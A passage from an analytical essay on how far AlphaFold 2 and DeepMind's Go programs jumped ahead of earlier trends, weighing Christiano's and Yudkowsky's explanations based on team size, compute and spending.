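The scores for 2016 and 2018 come from *Thoughts on AlphaFold @ Casp13* (automatic-ally, 2018), a blog post summarising AlQuraishi's essay. The earlier scores follow from the essay's comparisons. AlQuraishi calculated that AlphaFold's gain was about 1.8 times the average gain per round between 2012 and 2016, so a gain of 18 points implies an average of 10 points a round and a score of about 20 in 2012. He also judged the gain between 2014 and 2016 to be about as large as AlphaFold's, which leaves almost no progress between 2012 and 2014. Before that, he says, the curve was basically flat for roughly ten years. The score for 2020 is the median that DeepMind announced.

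These figures are rough. Random predictions score around 20, so the best group of 2012 probably scored a few points higher than the table suggests. AlQuraishi's graph shows averages, which a few failures can pull down, so comparing them with AlphaFold 2's median makes AlphaFold 2 look slightly better than it should. CASP's organisers also found the 2020 targets harder than those of the previous few rounds, which makes the last gain look smaller than it was.

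CASP ranks groups by adding up z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations a group's result on each protein lies above the average. *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough* gives AlphaFold a total of 52.8 on the hardest targets of 2018, compared with 36.6 for the next group. *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates* reports that AlphaFold 2 scored 244.0 over all targets in 2020, and that David Baker's group at the University of Washington came second with 92.1. The winner's total was about 1.4 times the runner-up's in 2018 and 2.6 times in 2020. However, z-scores depend on the other entrants, and a method can score higher because it is unlike the rest.

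Jumper and colleagues report that AlphaFold 2's typical error in the position of the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, which is less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4). The next best method had a typical error of 2.8 ångströms. With the side chains that branch off the backbone included, the errors were 1.5 ångströms for AlphaFold 2 and 3.5 for the next best method.

*AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (AlQuraishi, 2020) also reports that AlphaFold 2 made the best prediction for 88 of the 97 targets, compared with about a third for the first AlphaFold. Its median score over all targets was 92.4. On some proteins it scored almost 90 where the next best method scored 20, which is no better than chance. Only five of AlphaFold 2's 93 predictions scored below 70. Two of those five were for proteins studied with nuclear magnetic resonance, a technique that often shows floppy proteins without a well-defined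 shape. The other three were for parts of larger complexes, and AlphaFold 2 predicted only single chains.

DeepMind also tested the system on 3,144 protein chains that had no close match in its training data and whose structures became public after that data ended. The median backbone error was 1.46 ångströms. This was measured over whole chains, which are harder to predict than the separate sections that CASP scores, so the 2020 result was not due to lucky targets.

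### How AlphaFold 2 works

The first AlphaFold used a neural network to predict distances and a separate procedure to find a shape. AlphaFold 2 uses one network to predict atomic coordinates from sequences, so training can adjust every part of the network to improve the final structure.

AlphaFold 2's main input is an alignment of related protein sequences, which standard search tools collect from large databases. The Big Fantastic Database, one of these, contains about 2.2 billion sequences. Many come from metagenomics, in which researchers sequence all the genetic material in a sample of soil or seawater without first identifying the organisms. AlphaFold 2 can also use templates, the measured structures of related proteins, where these exist.

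The network works on two tables. One is the alignment, and the other has an entry for every pair of positions in the protein, with information about how the two lie relative to each other. Most earlier methods reduced the alignment to pairwise statistics before the network received it, whereas AlphaFold 2 receives the sequences themselves. AlQuraishi suggested that this lets it give little weight to sequences the search included by mistake, and perhaps use patterns involving more than two positions.

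A stack of 48 blocks, which DeepMind calls the Evoformer, refines the tables together. Each block does three things:

1. It updates the alignment using attention, an operation that gives each entry a weighted mixture of information from other entries. Training determines how to set the weights. The pair table also influences them, so the network's current estimate of the shape affects how it interprets the sequences.
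2. It updates the pair table from the alignment. For each pair of positions, it combines the two columns row by row and adds up the results. This is how evidence of co-evolution enters the pair table.
3. It updates each pair using triangles. If A is 5 ångströms from B, and B is 6 from C, then A and C cannot be more than 11 apart. The network therefore revises the entry for A and C using the entries for A and B and for B and C, with every other position taking a turn as B.

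Older methods predicted contacts from the alignment, and then the shape from the contacts. AlphaFold 2 also uses its estimate of the shape to interpret the alignment better, which improves the estimate again.

The structure module then converts the tables into coordinates. It treats each amino acid as a small rigid triangle with its own position and orientation. All the triangles start at the same point, facing the same way, and the module moves and rotates them over several rounds. Neighbours in the chain can separate during these rounds, which lets all parts of the protein move at once without dragging the rest of the chain along. The module uses a form of attention that accounts for distances in space, and its results do not depend on how the protein is oriented.

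Training reduces the following error:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k}\sum_{i}\min\left(c,\ \lVert T_k^{-1}(x_i) - \hat{T}_k^{-1}(\hat{x}_i)\rVert\right)$$

Here $x_i$ is the predicted position of atom $i$ and $\hat{x}_i$ is its measured position. $T_k^{-1}$ and $\hat{T}_k^{-1}$ convert these positions into coordinates centred on amino acid $k$ in the predicted and measured structures. The formula lines up the two structures on one amino acid at a time, measures how far each atom is from its correct place, and averages over all $N$ combinations of amino acid and atom. The cap $c$ limits how much a badly misplaced atom can contribute. A mirror image of a protein has the right distances but the wrong handedness, so it is penalised by this error but would not be by a score based only on distances.

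After the structure module finishes, AlphaFold 2 feeds its results back into the network and repeats the process, which DeepMind calls recycling. Four passes through 48 blocks give 192 intermediate stages, and DeepMind trained extra modules to show the structure at each one. The network found the right shape for both sections of the protein LmrP within the first few blocks, but it rearranged the structure of ORF8, a protein of the virus that causes Covid-19, many times and needed nearly all the stages.

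The network also estimates its own error at each position. DeepMind trained five versions of it, ran all five on each protein, and kept the prediction with the highest estimated accuracy.

DeepMind first trained the network on measured structures released up to April 2018. It also hid parts of the alignments and trained the network to fill them in, which taught it how positions depend on each other. It then used the network to predict about 350,000 unknown protein structures, kept the confident predictions, and trained a new network from scratch, with three-quarters of the examples coming from these predictions and the rest from the measured structures.

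DeepMind trained a new network on the confident predictions of an earlier one, but cropped the proteins and removed some of the related sequences. The new network had to reproduce the predictions from less information, which made it more accurate than the earlier network.

### Which parts mattered

Jumper and colleagues reran AlphaFold 2 on the CASP14 proteins with fewer sequence databases. The average score fell by 0.4 GDT points without the Big Fantastic Database, by 0.7 without MGnify, another metagenomic collection, and by 6.1 without either. Most proteins' scores hardly changed, but a few fell by more than 20 points. The two databases overlap, so either can replace most of the other, but some proteins have few known relatives outside them. Accuracy drops substantially when an alignment has fewer than about 30 sequences, and sequences beyond about 100 bring little improvement.

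No single part of AlphaFold 2's network accounts for its accuracy. A version with only one of the two triangle operations is still accurate, though less so than the full network. Recycling and training on predicted structures each improve accuracy considerably. A final clean-up with a physics program removes unrealistic bonds but does not raise the GDT score.

AlphaFold 2's accuracy depended much less on run-time compute than it first appeared. At the conference in 2020, DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, said each prediction had used 5 to 40 graphics processors for hours or days, an amount that AlQuraishi called insane. The CASP14 system ran the network repeatedly on different samples of the alignment. DeepMind later found that it could skip this with almost no loss of accuracy. Without the repeated runs, one version of the network took about a minute on one graphics processor to predict the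 structure of a protein of 384 amino acids, not counting the database search.

AlphaZero replaced a complicated chess program with a simple design that also worked for other games. AlphaFold 2 is more complicated and specialized. It contains few handmade rules, but DeepMind built its architecture around the geometry and evolution of proteins, and its accuracy comes from many parts working together.

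### How many years ahead of trend

The size of the jump depends on whether the first AlphaFold counts as part of the earlier trend or as part of DeepMind's break from it. If the trend ends in 2016, DeepMind raised the best score on the hardest targets from 40 to 87 in four years. The earlier rate, from 2012 to 2016, was 5 points a year, so

$$\frac{87-40}{5} - 4 \approx 5 \text{ years ahead}$$

A trend that includes the first AlphaFold rises 6.3 points a year from 2012 to 2018. AlphaFold 2 gained 29 points, which put it less than three years ahead of that trend. The first AlphaFold was less than two years ahead of the 2012–2016 trend.

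These figures are surprisingly small, partly because GDT cannot go above 100. A rise from 58 to 87 closes more than two-thirds of the gap to 100, and no further gain of that size is possible. The last column of the next table therefore measures progress by the remaining gap, which was about 80 points in 2012, 60 in 2016, 42 in 2018 and 13 in 2020. The calculation assumes that the earlier trend closed a constant proportion of the gap each year, and uses logarithms, as AI Impacts does for exponential trends. The rows that start in 2006 assume that the score was about 20 then, as in 2012.

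| Earlier trend | GDT points a year | Years ahead, by points | Years ahead, by remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–2016 | 5.0 | 5 | 17 |
| 2006–2016 | 2.0 | 20 | 49 |
| 2012–2018 | 6.3 | 3 | 9 |
| 2006–2018 | 3.2 | 7 | 20 |

The rows that start in 2006 are not very reliable, because progress was so slow before 2014 that small changes in the starting score change the lead by many years. If the best score in 2006 had been 25, the lead in the second row would grow from 20 years to 27. Slow early progress also makes the university groups' gain in 2016 look like a huge break from trend, at least as large as the first AlphaFold's. AlQuraishi remarks that the 2016 gain produced few headlines, if any.

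The choice between measuring progress in points and measuring it by the remaining gap matters more. In points, an improvement from 20 to 30, where both structures are nearly useless, counts as much as one from 80 to 90, where a model becomes accurate enough to compete with experiment. The remaining gap gives great weight to the last few points, although experimental structures contain errors too and AlQuraishi treats anything above 95 as within experimental accuracy. A biologist who wants to use the structures would probably find the second measure more relevant.

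AlQuraishi's expectations are a check that doesn't depend on either formula. In 2018 he expected the best method to get the overall shape of most proteins right by 2022, with a median score between 70 and 90. He expected the fine details, meaning scores above 90 for most targets, only in the late 2020s. When he heard in 2020 that DeepMind would declare the problem solved, he guessed a median of about 80, which would have been two years early. The actual median was 92.4, about eight years early. He compared it to having the image-recognition accuracy of 2020 in 2012.

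He had also allowed for fast progress. His 2018 essay says that if the trend including AlphaFold continued, the average score on the hardest targets might reach about 85 in four years. DeepMind reached that level in two years. He had warned against relying on that trend, because DeepMind's entry into the field was a one-time event and it might not repeat the gain from its excellent engineering, but its second improvement was larger than its first.

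Most of this evidence is consistent with AlphaFold 2 being five to ten years ahead of trend. That puts it close to the Go systems and near AI Impacts' threshold for a discontinuity. But the trend it broke was short. Progress was clear in only two earlier rounds, 2016 and 2018, and DeepMind won the second, so AI Impacts would probably hesitate to call the jump robust.

### Why the university groups lost

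The first AlphaFold team had about ten researchers, and AlQuraishi estimated that their academic rivals numbered in the low hundreds. He called the result an indictment of academic science. He did not think the field was too small to compete. He wrote that Go had only a handful of researchers and no direct applications, whereas protein folding was a central problem of biochemistry.

AlQuraishi blamed the way the academic groups worked. Many kept their ideas secret until the CASP results came out, so they learned from each other only once every two years, while people inside DeepMind could share ideas every day. Xu's group had worked out how to predict distances but used a simple folding program. Yang Zhang's group, which came second in 2018, still used contacts but had a much better folding program. AlQuraishi thought combining the two could perhaps have rivalled AlphaFold. Universities also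 employed almost no professional software engineers, and he thought much of AlphaFold's success came from skill in training large models.

He was harsher about drug companies. They had far more reason than Google to want predicted structures, yet they had spent almost nothing on new methods, and an outsider with virtually no experience in molecular science had beaten them.

AlQuraishi attributed roughly half of the first AlphaFold's improvement to simple ideas and half to engineering, and he expected university groups to make up much of the difference quickly. *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* notes that AlphaFold 2 won by a large margin in a year when other groups had also made major gains. AlQuraishi observed that the second-best group of 2020 was about where he had expected the leaders to be in 2022.

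In his 2020 essay, AlQuraishi put the members of the team first among the reasons for DeepMind's success. He thought money helped but organisation mattered more. DeepMind's researchers had little administrative work, stayed in the job for years and all worked towards one goal. The abstract describing AlphaFold 2 listed 18 joint first authors, which would be very unusual in a university, where students and young researchers need individual credit for their results. But AlQuraishi also thought that if many laboratories had reached the same point over ten years instead of four, they would have published more ideas along the way, including some that DeepMind never had and others that it tried and discarded.

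Christiano attributed DeepMind's lead in Go to how few people had worked on it. That explanation fits AlQuraishi's account of protein structure prediction poorly if one counts researchers, but somewhat better if one counts only teams large enough to build a system like AlphaFold 2.

### How soon others came close, and what remains

DeepMind said little at the conference about how AlphaFold 2 worked, and AlQuraishi complained that its talk barely resembled a methods talk. Even so, Baker's group released a similar system, RoseTTAFold, in mid-2021, about seven months after the results. RoseTTAFold passed information between the alignment, a table of pairs and a set of three-dimensional coordinates, and the group reported accuracy approaching AlphaFold 2's. DeepMind published its full method and made its code public in July 2021.

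The volunteers who built Leela Chess Zero worked from DeepMind's published description of AlphaZero and took about a year to match the best chess program. Baker's group had only an outline of AlphaFold 2. The group's speed suggests that knowing a problem can be solved, and roughly how, makes it much easier to solve. AlQuraishi made a similar point when he wrote that before AlphaFold 2 nobody knew whether the solution was a year or a century away.

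Progress on single proteins then nearly stopped, because little remained to gain. In *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues report that the share of targets for which the best prediction came within 1 ångström of the measured backbone did not increase over the latest three rounds, ending with CASP16 in 2024. They take this as a sign that predictions have reached the limit set by the accuracy of the experiments. AI Impacts found that jumps often come with faster progress afterwards, but progress on a metric with a maximum cannot stay fast for long. The next round, CASP17, is in 2026, and CASP usually presents its results towards the end of the year.

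AlphaFold 2 did not solve everything that people call protein folding. AlQuraishi listed the problem it had solved, the shape of a single chain, alongside several that it had not:

- the structure of a complex of several proteins
- the different shapes that one protein can take
- the process by which the chain folds
- predictions for proteins without known relatives

He expected most of these to need a lot of engineering but no new scientific idea. The exception was the folding process, which he thought might take 5 years or 100 to solve, because there are almost no experimental data to train on or test against.

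Jumper and colleagues report that AlphaFold 2 does worse on proteins with few related sequences and on proteins that get their shape mainly from contact with other proteins. DeepMind has since worked on protein complexes, and AlphaFold 3, announced in 2024, also predicts how proteins combine with DNA and with small molecules such as drugs.

### What the predictions have been worth

In a September 2021 conversation with Christiano, Yudkowsky asked whether AlphaFold 2 already met his description of a prototype that jumps to a large impact (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). Christiano answered that he had no idea what it was good for or how many people worked on the problem, and guessed that its value was "pretty small". He said he would be surprised by research whose value far exceeded its cost, but not by a return of ten times the cost in a case picked because it worked well.

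Yudkowsky also thought that neither AlphaFold 2 nor its predecessor had had much effect on the real world, though he considered AlphaFold 2, unlike its predecessor, good enough to start replacing other ways of finding protein structures. Scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, he said, and the rest of the time went to bureaucracy.

*Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) reports that decades of experiments had determined structures for only 17% of the amino acids in human proteins. DeepMind's first large set of predictions covered nearly all human proteins.

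Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that the number of new experimental structures has stayed almost the same since AlphaFold 2, which suggests that it has not replaced experiments. The number of papers reporting such experiments, including those in the leading journals, has also barely changed. Experimenters use the predictions as a starting point for interpreting their data, where they used to need a similar structure that someone had already measured. This practice became much more common after 2021, mostly for proteins without a similar measured structure.

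Yudkowsky was therefore wrong, at least so far, to expect replacement. Hill and Stein add that output may have held steady partly because established scientists prefer to keep doing the work they trained for, and that replacement could still come as the models improve.

Hill and Stein also compared how research that uses protein structures changed after 2021 for proteins with and without a measured structure. Before AlphaFold 2, only 8% of the 570,000 proteins in a curated database had one. The predictions added little for these proteins but provided the first structural information for the other 92%. Basic research on the proteins without a measured structure rose by 15 to 40% relative to the others, depending on the estimate, and the effect grew towards the end of the period. New papers on these proteins were also much more likely to cite AlphaFold, which supports the view that the predictions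 caused the change. Because the comparison is relative, part of the increase may be work that scientists would otherwise have done on better-known proteins.

Hill and Stein found no such effect in early drug development, when researchers test whether small molecules bind to a particular protein. Published tests on proteins that had lacked a structure showed no increase in the three years after the predictions appeared, though the data are noisy and companies often keep such tests private. AlQuraishi had expected little short-term change in drug discovery, because most of the cost comes in later stages and because AlphaFold 2 predicts the structures of proteins without a drug attached.

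The value of AlphaFold 2's predictions is hard to estimate in money. Measuring one structure can cost $100,000 or more, so a few hundred thousand predictions would have cost tens of billions of dollars to produce by experiment. That figure greatly overstates their value, since nobody had chosen to pay for most of those structures and laboratories still measure about as many as before. But basic research has already increased enough that "pretty small" seems to underestimate AlphaFold 2's scientific value. Christiano was referring to economic value, and the evidence does not yet contradict him on that. Yudkowsky's remark about the real world is fairly accurate if it refers only to medicines, but not if it includes biology.

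## The explanation from small teams and small budgets

DeepMind's lead over the earlier trend was about ten years in Go, five to ten years in protein structure prediction, and about one year in chess. Christiano attributes the jump in Go to how little work anyone had done on the game before DeepMind. By the same reasoning, the jump in chess should have been small, because many programmers had worked on it for decades. Protein folding is a harder test of this explanation because many researchers were already working on it.

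### Christiano's claim

In the log of his September 2021 discussion with Yudkowsky, Christiano said that a jump like AlphaGo's happens when a large laboratory takes over a record from an individual programmer. He thought such a jump amounted to "a few years" of progress, and that a field could avoid one without trillions of dollars of investment. A week later he calculated that the jump in Go was about ten years. His first estimate was therefore too low for Go, but the same cause could explain a larger jump.

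A graph of playing strength against the calendar doesn't show how many people were working on the problem, which might be two hobbyists one year and twenty full-time researchers the next. Christiano said he would measure progress in Go by how fast Elo rises with time or with research spending. To predict AlphaGo Zero, one would work out how strength depends on spending, then replace a single programmer's budget with that of a large DeepMind team. He expected most reasonable assumptions about this relationship to give roughly the right answer. He said he did not know in much detail what had happened in board games, and called his answer more a prediction than an explanation after the fact.

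Christiano gave no formula, but a simple one shows how the argument works. Suppose that strength $S$ rises by a fixed amount $a$ whenever the total research effort $R$ doubles:

$$S = a \log_2 R$$

If $R$ normally doubles every $T$ years, strength rises by $a/T$ a year. A project that quickly multiplies $R$ by a factor $F$ raises strength by $a \log_2 F$, so it is worth

$$T \log_2 F \text{ years of ordinary progress}$$

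Suppose people have done 40 person-years of work in a field, and the total doubles every five years. Fifteen people working for two years add 30 person-years, so $F$ is 1.75 and their project is worth about four years of progress. In a field with 4,000 person-years of work and the same doubling time, the same project is worth about 20 days.

Carl Shulman, a researcher who joined a later conversation between Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, gave a statistical reason for expecting large fields to progress smoothly. He said that when thousands or millions of people contribute, the law of large numbers works well as a first approximation, and that this has been true of computer science too. Suppose a year's progress is the sum of $n$ independent contributions whose sizes have a standard deviation about equal to their mean. The yearly total then typically varies by about $1/\sqrt{n}$ of its average,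 which is 50% for four contributions and 5% for 400. The argument fails if a single contribution can outweigh all the others, and Yudkowsky thinks that a single design change sometimes can.

Ajeya Cotra, who was defending Christiano's view in that conversation, added that the view applies only to measures that many people are trying hard to improve. Christiano would expect the cost of travelling a mile to fall smoothly, but he would not expect smooth progress in how high people could fly, because almost nobody was working on that before the first aeroplanes. AI Impacts' historical trends fit this idea loosely, since product features had far more jumps than other measures.

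### Brundage's correction for effort, data and hardware

Brundage made a similar argument in March 2016, just before the match with Lee Sedol. He proposed adjusting AlphaGo's performance for the effort, data and hardware behind it before treating it as a sign of fast progress in AI.

Brundage counted 15 to 20 people on the AlphaGo team, against one or two at Facebook. No other computer Go project had been that large, and he thought the closest comparisons were Deep Blue and Watson, the IBM system that won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011. We should expect progress when a large group of leading experts works on a problem, so their success is less surprising than a hobbyist's would be. Brundage would have been more impressed if DeepMind had reached the same strength by simply applying DQN, its earlier program for Atari video games, to Go. Instead, the team relied on people such as David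 Silver and Aja Huang, who already knew a great deal about Go and Go programs.

Brundage noted that AlphaGo had learned from a large collection of human games, but he had not checked what data its rivals used. The collection probably explains little of AlphaGo's lead, since Facebook's network also learned from human games. AlphaGo's advantage in data came from the positions DeepMind produced through self-play, which took a lot of computation.

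Brundage wanted separate records for small teams' programs on modest machines and large teams' programs on huge ones. Comparing AlphaGo's largest version with Crazy Stone mixes the two. From DeepMind's tests on different machines, he inferred that the same method would have failed ten or twenty years earlier for lack of computing power, and that ten or twenty years later it might have gone from amateur to superhuman in a single jump.

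That last point supports Yudkowsky's view as much as Christiano's. The longer a good method goes unused while computers keep improving, the larger the eventual jump. Christiano's view therefore depends on somebody trying the method early, when it is still weak.

Brundage concluded that AlphaGo was perhaps a few years ahead of the trend in reported performance. He thought it had always been possible to predict that a large new effort would beat a trend set by small teams. He wrote that it "isn't obvious" whether AlphaGo was also ahead of a trend adjusted for effort, because hardly anyone was modelling such trends. He did not produce an adjusted trend himself.

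Yudkowsky later replied briefly to Brundage on Twitter and continued to regard AlphaGo as a break in trend. In 2021 he restated the argument from effort to Christiano and dealt with it more fully. Suppose strength rises smoothly with spending, he argued, and Go programs improved sharply because DeepMind spent far more than anyone before. AGI could still arrive in the same way unless its developers will be competing in a market where everybody already spends as much as they can afford. Christiano accepted that this was a separate prediction.

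### Staff, compute and cost

Epoch AI, a research institute that studies AI trends, estimates how many arithmetic operations developers used to train well-known systems. The table gives its estimates to one significant figure. The estimate for AlphaGo Master is the least certain, because DeepMind never published a full description of the system. Years count from the start of each project, and a dash means no useful figure is available.

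| System | People | Years of work | Training compute (operations) | Cost of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | one main programmer | about 10 | very little | – |
| Facebook's Go program, 2015 | 2 authors | about 1 | – | – |
| AlphaGo, Fan Hui version | 15–20 | about 2 | 4 × 10²⁰ | – |
| AlphaGo, Lee Sedol version | 15–20 | about 2 | 2 × 10²¹ | – |
| AlphaGo Master | – | about 3 | 2 × 10²³ | – |
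| AlphaGo Zero | 17 authors | about 3½ | 3 × 10²³ | $35 million at rental prices |
| Stockfish 8 | volunteers | 8 | none (handcrafted evaluation) | – |
| AlphaZero | 13 authors | about 4 | 4 × 10²² | – |
| AlphaFold, 2018 | about 10 | about 2 | 1 × 10²⁰ | – |
| AlphaFold 2 | 34 authors | about 4 | 3 × 10²¹ | $34,000 at rental prices |
| University groups in CASP | low hundreds in all | decades | – | – |

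DeepMind did not publish the cost of any of these systems. The engineer Dan Huang calculated in 2018 that renting enough of Google's chips to repeat the 40-day training of AlphaGo Zero would cost about $35 million. Google owned the chips, so it must have paid much less.

The figure for AlphaFold 2 comes from a similar calculation. DeepMind trained it for about eleven days on 128 cores of Google's third-generation chips, and Google rented out eight of these cores for around $8 an hour. The total is about $128 an hour, or $34,000 for the run. This covers only one complete training run, not the four years of salaries or the earlier experiments.

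Author counts are a poor measure of work, since some authors contributed for only a few weeks and some engineers may not be listed. They still show that DeepMind's teams were all of moderate size, from about ten people to a few dozen. Training compute varied far more. AlphaGo Zero used about 3,000 times as much as the first AlphaFold and 100 times as much as AlphaFold 2.

AlphaGo Zero's training compute was also extreme for its time. According to Epoch, the compute used to train notable AI systems has doubled about every six months since around 2010. Beginning with AlphaGo in late 2015, companies also built a group of large systems that used 10 to 100 times as much as the others. AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero lie far above even the trend for these large systems. Epoch's trend for record-setting systems fitted the data much better when its researchers left these two out. In 2020, almost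 three years after AlphaGo Zero, OpenAI used about as much compute to train GPT-3.

The amount of compute used for AlphaGo Zero was as unusual as the result, which supports Christiano's explanation. If AlphaGo Zero had been far ahead in strength with an ordinary amount of compute, he would have had to explain the jump by ideas or skill alone.

Earlier spending on computer Go was no guide to this increase. Google had developed its chips for other purposes and could switch thousands of them to Go. Anyone estimating how fast a field might move would have had to consider the resources of every company that might enter it, as well as those already working in it.

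### How much of AlphaGo's lead the compute explains

Splitting AlphaGo's lead between compute and ideas requires knowing how much extra compute improves play. Andy Jones measured this in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) using Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. He trained many versions of an AlphaZero-style program with different amounts of compute, on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9. Adding compute made little difference at first, then raised strength steadily until the program played perfectly. During the steady rise, ten times as much training compute added about 500 Elo points, or 150 per doubling, and the rate was much the same on every board size.

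Full-board Go is a much larger game, but DeepMind's results suggest a similar rate. The 40-day version of AlphaGo Zero played about six times as many training games as the three-day version and had a network twice as deep, so it used about twelve times as much compute. It was 500 to 700 Elo points stronger. Twelve times the compute is 3.6 doublings, so it gained 140 to 190 points per doubling.

The next table applies Jones's rate to DeepMind's Go programs, using Epoch's estimates of compute and DeepMind's ratings.

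| Step | Increase in training compute | Doublings | Gain expected at 150 Elo a doubling | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan Hui version to Lee Sedol version | 5 times | 2.3 | 350 | 600 |
| Lee Sedol version to Master | 100 times | 6.6 | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| Master to AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | 1.5 times | 0.6 | 100 | 300 |
| All three steps | 750 times | 9.5 | 1,450 | 2,000 |

On this estimate, training compute accounts for nearly three-quarters of the playing strength DeepMind's programs gained after the match with Fan Hui. The largest gain, from the Lee Sedol version to Master, is almost exactly the size expected from the extra compute.

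However, DeepMind also cut the hardware used during play, from 48 chips for the Lee Sedol version to 4 for Master and AlphaGo Zero. Jones found that a tenfold increase in training compute could make up for a roughly fifteenfold cut in run-time compute. At that rate, a twelvefold cut loses as much strength as three halvings of training compute, or about 450 points. The net contribution of compute then falls to 1,000 points, half of the total, which leaves the other half to ideas and engineering.

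The final AlphaGo Zero was about ten years ahead of trend at Christiano's rate of 200 Elo points a year. Ordinary hardware progress would have provided about one doubling between 2015 and 2017, so about 1,300 of the 1,450 points came from unusual spending, or about 850 after the deduction for run-time hardware. Subtracting 850 to 1,300 points shortens the lead by four to six and a half years and leaves about four to six years, which is close to what Christiano meant by "a few years". But the remaining lead roughly doubles if it is measured against only the half of the old trend that came from better programs.

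The calculation leaves out the 1,200 points between Crazy Stone and the version that beat Fan Hui. Crazy Stone used so little training compute that the ratio of the two programs' training compute would be meaningless, and Jones's rate doesn't apply to a program that hardly learns. Run-time hardware and the value network contributed to that gain.

The split is approximate for other reasons too. Jones tested one algorithm, while DeepMind changed its algorithm between versions. Ratings from games between related programs tend to be too high, which could make the share credited to ideas look larger than it was. Compute and ideas also depend on each other. Before DeepMind's methods existed, nobody could have turned a hundred times more compute into 1,000 Elo points, because Crazy Stone had no way to use it for training.

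Later ideas replaced much of the compute. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) described KataGo, a program based on AlphaZero's method, and compared it with ELF OpenGo, Facebook's copy of AlphaZero. ELF had needed about 2,000 graphics processors for around two weeks. KataGo became stronger than ELF in 19 days on fewer than 30 processors, using about a fiftieth of the compute. At 150 Elo points per doubling of compute, Wu's improvements were equivalent to about 850 points, and he published them only sixteen months after AlphaGo Zero. Some were specific to Go, such as teaching the network to predict which player would own each point of the board at the end, but many would work in other games.

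KataGo fits Christiano's account in that DeepMind had left easy improvements undiscovered, which is typical of a young field that has just received a lot of money. It complicates the account because Wu was the paper's only author, and his employer, a trading firm, provided the computers. Once DeepMind had shown what to build, an individual programmer could again lead the field in efficiency. Being first had required a large laboratory, at least in 2016.

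### Does the explanation hold for protein folding?

The claim that few people worked on the problem is wrong for protein folding. AlQuraishi estimated that academic researchers outnumbered the first AlphaFold team by at least ten to one. An established research group, not a lone programmer, held the structure prediction record in 2016, before DeepMind took it.

The claim that little money was needed is also wrong if the cost of data is included. At $100,000 for each measured structure, AlphaFold 2's training data cost roughly $10 billion to produce. Most of that was public money spent for other reasons, and DeepMind got the data free.

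Compute explains much less in protein structure prediction than it does in Go. A university with a good grant could have afforded AlphaFold 2's final training run, and the first AlphaFold used less compute than the earliest version of AlphaGo. Baker's university group came close to AlphaFold 2 within months, which it could not have done if DeepMind had won by outspending everyone on chips.

The narrower claim that each group did little engineering fits the evidence better. It matches AlQuraishi's complaints that the academic groups were secretive with one another and short of software engineers. Building a system with as many interacting parts as AlphaFold 2 took a team that could test hundreds of combinations over several years. No university group had put nearly that much work into a single program, though the field as a whole had done more work than DeepMind.

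The formula for small fields gives very different results depending on which effort one counts. If $R$ is the work of the whole field, perhaps a few thousand person-years, DeepMind's team of a few dozen added only a few percent, and the formula predicts a gain of months. If $R$ is the work behind the best single program, perhaps 50 person-years, then 100 more would triple it, and the formula predicts a gain of eight years at the same five-year doubling time, which is close to the measured lead. These totals are guesses, but changing them by a factor of two would not reverse the comparison.

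Go fits the narrower version too. Many people had written Go programs since 1968, but they mostly worked separately, and no one had put 15 people on one program. In chess, by contrast, Stockfish's code was open, its volunteers had improved the same program for years, and AlphaZero's lead over it was small.

The narrower version is harder to use for prediction, though, because anyone can count the people in a field but only an insider knows how well they work together. In 2016 protein folding would have looked like a mature subject with a long record of public competition, and Christiano's rule would probably have classed it as safe from sudden jumps. He could still say that the rule was meant for fields with serious commercial investment, and drug companies had spent almost nothing on structure prediction. Hill and Stein's results on early drug testing suggest that the companies may have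 been right to spend so little.

### When spending itself jumps

Even if Christiano is right that DeepMind's results lie on a smooth curve of progress against effort, the effort rose suddenly. People following Go in 2015 saw programs make many years' worth of progress in two. They could have predicted this from a graph of progress against spending only if they had known how much DeepMind was about to spend. For anyone preparing for a dangerous AI system, progress over time matters more than progress relative to spending.

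Christiano replies that nobody can raise spending so sharply in an economically important field, because others will already have invested heavily in it. In 2021 he guessed that the world was spending about $10 billion a year on AI research and $100 billion on computer hardware research. He expected this spending to grow to trillions before AI transformed the economy. A project like AlphaGo would then compete with an industry that had already spent trillions in total and was limited mainly by the supply of skilled workers.

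The formula shows how strong this reply is if its premise holds. Take an industry that has spent $1 trillion and doubles its total every two years. A newcomer who spends $10 billion raises the total by 1%, which is worth about ten days of progress. Christiano said that a jump from $100 billion spent in all of history to $1 trillion spent in a single year would weaken his view. That would multiply the total by eleven and, with the same doubling time, produce seven years of progress in one.

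Yudkowsky doubted that the money would go to the right place, because a field can receive a trillion dollars while the crucial design at its edge gets hardly any. He noted that several small groups were building Go programs for prestige, but no other medium-sized team with a company's chips was trying to build a system like AlphaGo. He argued that important advances often come where there is too little investment for two groups to be working on the same thing. He borrowed the investor Peter Thiel's word "secrets" for valuable facts that people could discover but few believe in. Yudkowsky understood Christiano's view to rule out one company spending $1 billion on the path to AGI before anyone else has spent $100 million on it.

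He gave the Wright brothers' aeroplane and the first nuclear reactor as examples. In the log by Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano answered that the aeroplane had to become much better before it was important, and that it turned into an industry as it improved. He thought few people had worked on it because it was still so far from being useful. He conceded more on nuclear weapons, which he called the outer limit of what looked plausible for AI. He noted, however, that the United States accounted for about 35% of the world's munitions spending during the war, and that the Manhattan Project took a couple of percent of the total. The bomb therefore came from the country already spending the most on weapons, whereas DeepMind had not been a leading spender on Go before AlphaGo.

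Yudkowsky's other objection was that heavy investment does not guarantee smooth progress. He pointed to the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, which was ahead of its rivals even though companies in its industry invest billions. Financial markets have far more participants than chipmaking and are easier to enter, yet he had read about the Chinese property company Evergrande's troubles weeks before its shares and related ones fell sharply. If investors could be that late with their own money at stake, he saw no reason to expect companies to invest in early forms of AGI on time. Christiano agreed that a company could still pull ahead in an industry that spends hundreds of billions, but thought it would be hard. He also thought competitors had not tried very hard to catch TSMC, because the possible profit was small compared with what AI would offer.

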